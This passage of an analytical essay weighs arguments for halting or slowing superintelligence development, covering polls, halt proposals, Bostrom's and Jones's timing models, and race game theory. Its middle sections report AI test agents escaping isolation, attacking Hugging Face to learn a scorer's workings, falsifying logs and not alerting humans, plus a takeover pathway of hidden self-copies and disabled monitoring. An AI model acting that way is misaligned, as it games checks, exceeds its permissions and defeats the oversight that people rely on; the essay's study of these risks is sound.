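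The signatories include five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. This range is useful to a political campaign. Most of these people have no special knowledge of AI, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much to create modern machine learning. In 2023, Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. Hinton has called 10% within twenty years a reasonable figure, but has also said he actually thinks the risk is above 50%.

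The institute released a poll of Americans alongside the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because the 95% who did not support unregulated development may include people with no opinion and people who would accept a regulated race.

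Other American polls from autumn 2026 also found a lot of worry, but the support for stopping depends on the question:

- 64% said that AI was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026).
- 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- More than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).
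- 68% of voters backed a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).
- Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*.

The last two look contradictory. They could both be right if many people would ban superintelligence but keep improving ordinary AI, or if some people agree with whichever proposal a pollster reads to them.

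### What would end a halt

People who call for a halt disagree about how long it should last. The shortest well-known proposal, in a 2023 open letter, was for developers to pause the largest training runs for at least six months.

| Kind of halt | Whose reasons support it | What the time is for | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | People who think ASI is unnecessary | Building AI tools for particular jobs, such as finding medicines | Nothing |
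| Conditional ban | The Statement on Superintelligence | Safety research and public debate | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Conditional ban | MIRI's governance team | Solving alignment, potentially over decades | Catastrophic risks brought under control |
| Conditional ban | Yudkowsky and Soares | Making people more intelligent through biotechnology | Researchers able to succeed on the first attempt |
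| Pause of fixed length | The 2023 letter | Agreeing on shared safety rules | A date |

The line between a permanent and a conditional ban is not always clear. The actor Stephen Fry signed the statement, but he said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists could never honestly agree that it was safe, and the ban would be permanent. Stuart Russell, the author of a standard AI textbook, also signed the statement and says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement does not specify how broad the scientific consensus must be or who would measure it.

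Yudkowsky and Soares oppose a permanent ban. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the book's online supplement, they expect that somebody would eventually evade the ban or find a much cheaper way to build ASI. They think preventing this indefinitely would probably take draconian control over what people think and do. They also want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars. They propose waiting until biotechnology produces researchers so capable that they would never expect an engineering project to finish on time unless it would.

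This plan is very slow. Even if genetic engineers could do it safely tomorrow, the first children would need about 25 years to grow up and train as scientists. If the biotechnology failed, the ban would have no clear end.

A pause of fixed length is easier to accept because everyone knows when it will end. But unless governments agree to renew it, it will end then even if nobody has learned anything.

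### The attack on Hugging Face

The most important new evidence for a halt comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 hacking tasks, each of which requires an agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden code. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

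*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 8 July, agents began leaving one another messages in a service that OpenAI provided for installing software. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of starting the message board, they had found how to produce the hidden code for any task, but they expected the scorer to check their logs and reject a code obtained improperly. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Agents also developed ways to falsify their logs, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside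 their task. A few briefly considered alerting a human, but none did, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

OpenAI missed several warnings. According to its technical report, one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided that they did not need to stop it. In early July, staff found that agents had taken control of the software service. The staff blocked the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing two days later. After Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

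Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They were not paid, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential information. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, but they could not run the research prototype that had led the attack. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are the questions that matter most for the risk of extinction.

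### From a cheating agent to extinction

The incident strongly supports the claim that developers cannot reliably control what training produces. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. One agent, told to recreate a program it could not see, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident.

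The investigation of the attack also supports the claim that people's means of checking AI are falling behind. The investigators had more text than they could read, so they relied on AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them.

The claim that people could not recover has much less support. OpenAI blocked the test, rebuilt the systems the agents had compromised, and had stopped running the research prototype by 25 July. The agents were trying to pass an exam, and OpenAI saw little sign that they aimed to deceive human reviewers. It also found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models can make this kind of break-in more than a hundred times less likely.

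OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security in the Hugging Face hack, according to CyberScoop. Some critics blame ordinary bad security. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said of some of the accounts the agents reached that "the front door was left open", according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem and objects to accounts that treat the agents as people. But better security would not have removed the agents' tendency to look for weaknesses. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

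Cotra draws a much darker conclusion than the joint investigation. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that agents could soon secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company, recruit the company's newer models and disable its monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could gain control of it, and then power over governments that depended on its systems. Her "50%" describes how far the behaviour has come, not the probability of a takeover. The later steps require agents to keep a hidden goal for months, which nobody observed in July.

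How much the incident should raise anyone's estimate of extinction risk depends on how much more likely it was in a world heading for extinction than in one where AI turns out well. Suppose someone put the risk at 10% beforehand. If they think the incident was twice as likely in a world heading for extinction, their estimate should rise to about 18%. If they think it was only 1.2 times as likely, because models given impossible tasks and no safeguards would probably cheat in either world, their estimate should rise to about 12%. The incident is therefore a good reason to distrust companies' present controls, but it doesn't justify raising an estimate from 10% to 90%.

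In their online answers, Yudkowsky and Soares reject waiting for clearer evidence because nobody knows at what level of ability AI becomes too dangerous to stop. Cotra doubts that there will be another warning this clear, since deceptive agents might leave less evidence.

### Who agreed to the risk

The argument from consent would apply even if developing ASI would probably turn out well. A surgeon needs a patient's permission even for an operation that will probably help. A few AI companies are risking everyone's life, and nobody can opt out. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," said Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, in Hardin's announcement. The statement's second condition, public buy-in, is meant to address this complaint. Without it, the prohibition would stay in place even if every scientist thought ASI was safe.

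No society asks for everyone's permission before it allows cars or power stations, because a single objector could then block anything. People usually consent through governments, which set limits on the risks that companies may create. A law that allowed ASI research under strict conditions would therefore answer part of the complaint, but only for the country that passed it, because Americans cannot accept a risk of extinction on behalf of Kenyans.

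A halt also affects people without their consent. A patient whose disease ASI might have cured has not agreed to wait. Supporters of a halt can reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If so, there is a reason to halt besides the expected number of deaths, though not for someone who judges actions only by their results.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

A halt is useful only if researchers can make progress during it, and many doubt they can without more capable models. Before large language models, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, and much of their work was theoretical.

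In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument was better in 2015 than it is now. They say existing models have already given researchers enough material for decades of work. Nobody knows exactly why Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened its users, or what happens inside a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. The Hugging Face transcripts support their view, since three specialists with plenty of AI help could answer only some of the questions about a single week.

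But MIRI also argues that many of the problems with superintelligence do not appear in weaker systems. If so, decades of studying today's models could leave researchers unprepared for the problems that matter most. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, so they want more intelligent researchers and an entirely different approach to AI. They also warn that a partial understanding of current models would probably help people build more efficient models long before it helped anyone align them, so even safety research could make a ban harder to maintain.

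Others think safety research needs capable AI to do the work. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people can trust to do it. A halt that came too early would prevent such a model from being built.

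Today's models may already be capable enough to help with alignment research. Levent Alpöge, who directed the work on the Riemann hypothesis, credits Claude with a decisive step in the proof. Alignment research is harder to check than mathematics, but a more capable model would not change that, and its mistakes might be harder to spot. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that automated alignment research depends mainly on building institutions able to carry it out. If so, a halt would give people time to build them.

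If safety research needs stronger models, a complete ban could prevent the experiments scientists would need before agreeing to lift it. Supporters of the ban would then have to allow a few such experiments under close supervision, or accept that their conditional ban might be permanent.

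## The case against a halt, and for slowing down instead

Someone can oppose a halt without believing that ASI is safe. They can argue that waiting also kills people, that developers who care less about safety would take over the work, that AI would advance suddenly once the halt ended, or that nobody should hold the power needed to enforce one. Some opponents, including Dario Amodei, want developers to slow down but not stop.

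### What a year of delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, out of about 8.2 billion. Suppose ASI would prevent every one of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives. But if safety researchers used the year well, the delay would also save lives by making extinction less likely. The reduction in risk at which the two balance is

60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

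If a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than the share of people who die in a year, it saves more living people than it loses. The reduction needed is slightly smaller when the risk is high, because some of the people who die during the delay would otherwise have died in the disaster. If the risk starts at 20%, a reduction of 0.6 percentage points is enough.

In the earlier invented example, researchers used a halt to cut the risk of disaster from 10% to 2%. By this measure, that halt would be worth up to about eleven years of delay. A century-long ban would not be worth it, because nearly everyone now alive would die before it ended. Cutting the risk by 0.7 points a year will seem easy to someone who puts it at 50%, but someone who puts it at 1% would need researchers to remove most of the danger in a single year.

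The calculation omits considerations on both sides. It counts only people now alive, but extinction would also prevent every later generation, and giving those generations any weight favours delay. It assumes that ASI would end death at once, but new medicines would need trials, factories and hospitals. Most people who die in a given year are old, so unless ASI could make them young again, they would lose fewer years of life than the average victim of extinction. In favour of speed, ASI might relieve poverty and illness, or help to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Delay could also make extinction more likely, if the other objections to a halt are right.

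### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom (2026) gives the most detailed version of this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building ASI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without ASI is not safe either. He deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist.

His first model compares launching ASI immediately with never launching it. Without ASI, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

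(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. More generally, the cut-off is 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after ASI, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If ASI added only 20 years to the average life and did not improve its quality, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

His second model allows for waiting. The risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

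t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 a year, it produces these waits:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
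| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves quickly, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little unless the risk is extreme.

The formula also implies a level of risk at which to stop waiting, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety improves by 10% a year, that level is 19%, so under the model it is best to launch ASI even with almost a one-in-five chance that it kills everyone. The level is this high largely because Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. Only about 0.7% of people die in a given year, because most deaths come in old age. With the actual rate, the level would be about 6%. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait would then be almost twelve years instead of eight months, or a little less if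 we account for the ageing of today's population.

Other assumptions move the launch date earlier or later. Valuing future years less than present ones usually lengthens the wait, as does a dislike of gambling with one's life. Assuming a big improvement in quality of life shortens it. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight would also mean launching sooner.

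Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after developers have a finished AGI system, when they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. In many versions of his model, the best policy is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

This plan requires developers to be able to stop when competition is most intense. Bostrom concedes that a leader can pause alone only as long as its lead lasts, and that leads are now only months long. The plan also assumes that people could safely study the finished system, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

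In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to restricting the analysis to people alive today. He also doubts that most of them would accept a large risk of imminent death for a thousand-year life, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds ASI. Some readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong complained that its assumptions settle the answer in advance. They argued that if very long lives for the present generation justify almost any gamble, and only ASI can provide them, the conclusion follows without the paper's calculations. Others pointed out that ASI could lead to something worse than extinction, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled it.

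Bostrom replied that he does not think ethics is only about the interests of existing people, and that he was working out what one part of a more complicated view implies. He also agreed that progress in ordinary longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Longer life has a much greater effect on the answer than wealth does. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a probability δ of ending the world in each year of use. Another year of use gains g, measured as a share of a year's consumption. It costs δ × v(c), where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should therefore use the AI until

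v(c*) = g/δ.

In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of ending the world, g/δ is 10 and people should use it. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5, and they should shut it down immediately. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate how sensitive the answer is.

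How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At a 1% yearly risk, society would then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, so more money soon adds little. Society would then stop after four and a half years, when it was 57% richer and had accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

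In a second model, people face the danger only once, when they adopt the AI. They should go ahead if the risk is below

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI),

where U is the total well-being that society can expect, with later years counting for less. Jones obtains these cut-offs:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
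|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only about 7%. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, makes a 29% risk acceptable with fast growth. The acceptable risk is higher because people gain little from more wealth once they are rich, but value a second century of life about as much as the first.

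The case for hurrying therefore rests mostly on medical benefits, and it is weaker if less dangerous AI could find the same cures. A halt that exempted narrow medical AI would sacrifice less than either model assumes.

Jones also notes that it may be best to delay using the AI while researchers make it safer, an option his models leave out. Houlden (2024) extended the analysis to pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. After correcting a coding error that had hidden some of the results, he found that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions. Jones (2025) discusses another way to reduce the risk, spending money, in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* If a life is worth $10 million, the figure behind his earlier models, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth $100,000 to each American, or two and a half years of consumption.

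### Handing the lead to someone worse

The replacement argument also applies to a halt, because if careful companies stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones would still build ASI. Bostrom adds that a national ban might exempt military work, which would move research from companies to armed forces, where outsiders can see less of it and developers may put less effort into alignment. If a halt raised the risk of extinction from 10% to 15% in this way, expected deaths would rise by 410 million, in addition to any benefits lost through delay.

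Supporters of a halt reply that this objection applies only to stopping alone. An agreement that also bound China and other rivals would leave nobody to take the lead. They also argue that if nobody knows how to control an ASI, a dictator who builds one first will not control it either.

Amodei says America's lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. That might be enough for a short American pause, but not for the many years of safety research that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks are necessary. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if China's leaders were determined to race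 whatever happened, America would resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

His plan carries some risk of losing ground during the talks but offers a chance at a deal. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what China's government would do and whether each side could check that the other had stopped.

### The jump after a pause

When a ban on large training runs ended, developers could use all the better chips and algorithms developed in the meantime, and AI might advance as much in months as it otherwise would have in years. People call this accumulated potential an overhang.

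At the growth rates given earlier, effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, so a three-year pause could end in a roughly 1,400-fold jump. Without the pause, developers would have released several generations of models in that time, and people could have learned from the failures of each. Bostrom also describes an extreme case in which the pause lasts until an ordinary home computer can run a dangerous model, and nobody can control who has such a model.

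The jump would take AI roughly to where it would have been anyway, so the danger of an overhang is that ASI could arrive suddenly, since an overhang does not by itself make it arrive sooner. A short pause would create little overhang. At the same rates, the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have produced a jump of little more than threefold.

The size of the jump also depends on what else stops. If developers who could not train larger models stopped increasing their spending on hardware, three years of better chips and algorithms would produce a 91-fold jump. If governments also managed to stop research on algorithms, the jump would be only 3.4-fold, less than developers now gain in a single year. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban that research as well as the computing infrastructure for advanced AI, so this objection applies much less to their proposal than to a pause on training alone.

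Governments could also lift a halt in stages, perhaps by letting the largest training run grow only tenfold each year. People would then see the intermediate models. But this would add to the delay, and developers who already owned the chips would be under great pressure to skip a stage.

### The power to enforce a halt

The broader a halt is, the more control it takes to enforce. Banning research on algorithms means telling people what they may study on their own computers. Bostrom warns that an apparatus strong enough to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. He also warns that a worldwide prohibition might become permanent, because the work could not continue in any country. Officials who decided which projects were exempt could also keep the most powerful AI for themselves.

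This problem gets worse with time. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today. If algorithms kept becoming three times more efficient each year, the same run would need about 400 of those chips in five years. Inspectors who began by monitoring a few enormous data centres would end up searching for hardware that fits in a small room.

Supporters of a halt can answer that a race to ASI concentrates power too. A company or government that built a controllable ASI first might be able to dominate everyone else, with fewer legal limits than an inspection agency would have. Supporters could also reduce the danger of abuse by giving the agency narrow powers that expire unless legislators renew them, and by dividing control among several countries.

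This reply is convincing for a halt that lasts a few years and covers only the largest data centres, since governments already inspect banks and nuclear plants without becoming dictatorships. It is much less convincing for a ban lasting decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect that enforcing a permanent ban would probably require draconian control.

### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

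In his September 2026 essay, Amodei explains why he now wants to slow progress, although in 2023 he thought a pause made little sense. He had asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or hacking. Studying them to learn about the dangers of advanced AI seemed to him like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

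He changed his mind because recursive self-improvement had sharply accelerated AI since about the summer of 2026, and because of the later attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's view of 2023 matches Bostrom's belief that a late pause is worth more than an early one. Bostrom adds that if a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to repeat it when it mattered. But the pause proposed in the 2023 letter was meant to give time to agree on shared safety rules as well as to do research. Governments did not need advanced models to set up a regulator, and Amodei is now asking for one, when there is much less time to build it.

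His September plan has three steps, which can overlap:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI may advance. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
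3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, Amodei still thought a halt was infeasible and undesirable. He thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how developers train, test and protect their models, and that good choices can make it very small. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the chance of a bad outcome is fixed.

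This is a better description of engineering than a single fixed probability, but it does not count against a halt. If two years of extra care could halve a 10% risk, the delay would save 410 million expected lives and lose at most about 120 million. That is true whether developers advance slowly during those years or stop entirely. Amodei's case for slowing down instead of stopping therefore needs another reason, such as what rivals would do during a halt or what researchers can learn only from newer models.

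### Five principles and a waiting period

The November essay proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh and Lifland set out its five parts:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run.
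3. **Embedded evaluators.** The first step of the September plan would become compulsory.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing.** The government would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei wants to prevent recursive self-improvement that runs without human involvement, but he would still let AI companies use models for routine jobs such as filtering data, as they have long done. The speed limit would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

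Lifland estimates the effect of such a wait if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in the models. In his median forecast, which is highly uncertain, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The delays are presumably limited in part because people and older models would keep working during each wait.

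By the earlier calculation, a five-month delay would lead to at most about 25 million deaths, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.3 percentage points. But five months is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. To gain that much time, the agency would have to make the wait much longer, or often use the fifth principle to block models.

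### The charge of regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that these proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. The best-known critic who favors deregulation is David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and still his adviser. He accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep competitors out. In September he called the concern about AI "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated".

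Sacks's simplest argument is that companies that want to slow down can do so without asking the government for permission (*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt, 2026). He would rely on product liability rather than a government approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic does have something to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that it was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Slowing all developers could help the leader stay ahead. But Karpf's conclusion differs from Sacks's. He wants regulation because he thinks a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors are likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he does not want the industry to police itself.

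A company can have a selfish motive for proposing a good law. These rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, although a challenger would face the full burden just as it caught up. The rules would also bind Anthropic and let the government block its models. Sacks is right that any company can slow down alone, but if several agree to slow down together, competition authorities might treat it as collusion, which is one reason to involve the government.

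Liability works well for ordinary accidents but not for a disaster whose damages no company could pay. Amodei wants to keep the existing liability rules and add regulation. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, which suggests that his company isn't merely seeking one convenient set of federal rules.

### The charge that the race goes on

Other critics think pacing does far too little. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports several of the proposals but argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, and so leads others to race too. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will get its rivals to improve theirs, but he admits that a company that is ahead also speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, other companies could copy all of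 them and still end in disaster.

Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver must stop rather than just slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he calculates that if six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, waiting 14 days after each would gain 84 days at most. Waiting 60 to 90 days after each would gain 12 to 18 months, but only if nobody makes any progress during the waits. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its competitors do.

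Amodei's defenders can reply that a company that stops alone gives up its influence over both its rivals and the law. This is reasonable if that influence produces a slowdown long enough to matter. Lifland, who welcomes much of the plan, doubts that an American slowdown could last that long. In his view, the United States would use up its lead over China well before researchers knew how to build ASI safely, and would then have to end the slowdown or reach an agreement with China.

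## Whether holding back serves the interests of rivals

An international slowdown would last only if each government thought it was better off keeping the agreement than breaking it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected governments to see more advantage in breaking it. In a 2024 essay quoted in the LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he called hopes for a safety treaty fanciful, because "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". Whether he is right depends mostly on how much the winner would gain compared with what everyone would lose in a disaster.

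### Two games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual case for racing with these payoffs, where the first number in each cell is America's and the second is China's:

| | China holds back | China races |
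|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

America gets more by racing whatever China does: 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each side does better by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

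Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a race to ASI looks more like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **America races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

America still does best to race if China races, but it now does best to hold back if China does. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which both race and one in which both hold back, because neither side can gain by changing course alone. Both sides prefer the one in which nobody races. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

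In a trust game, an agreement only has to make each side confident enough that the other will comply. That is much easier than in a prisoner's dilemma, where the agreement must punish cheating heavily enough to change the payoffs. If t is the probability that China holds back, America's expected payoff is 10t from holding back and 2t + (1 − t) from racing, so it should hold back whenever t is above one in nine. With payoffs like these, governments could rely on inspections that missed a lot of cheating.

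The numbers in both tables are only illustrations. More detailed models derive the payoffs from assumptions about how the race works.

### More rivals, and rivals who know more

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first such models. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so precautions reduce a team's lead. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

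A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also costs it ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

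s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals, when they dislike those rivals more, or when taking risks matters more than skill, which is what a low μ means.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

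| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The harm from extra knowledge is more surprising than the harm from extra teams. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to take fewer precautions and overtake it.

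Extra teams can occasionally make a race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters far more than risk-taking, only weak teams skimp on safety, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. At μ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

But the teams in this model cannot stop building and choose only how carefully to do it. The results therefore show what makes a race dangerous, not whether the racers would agree to end it.

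### When fear of losing control outweighs fear of losing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give two states a choice between racing and a moratorium. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. The model has five quantities:

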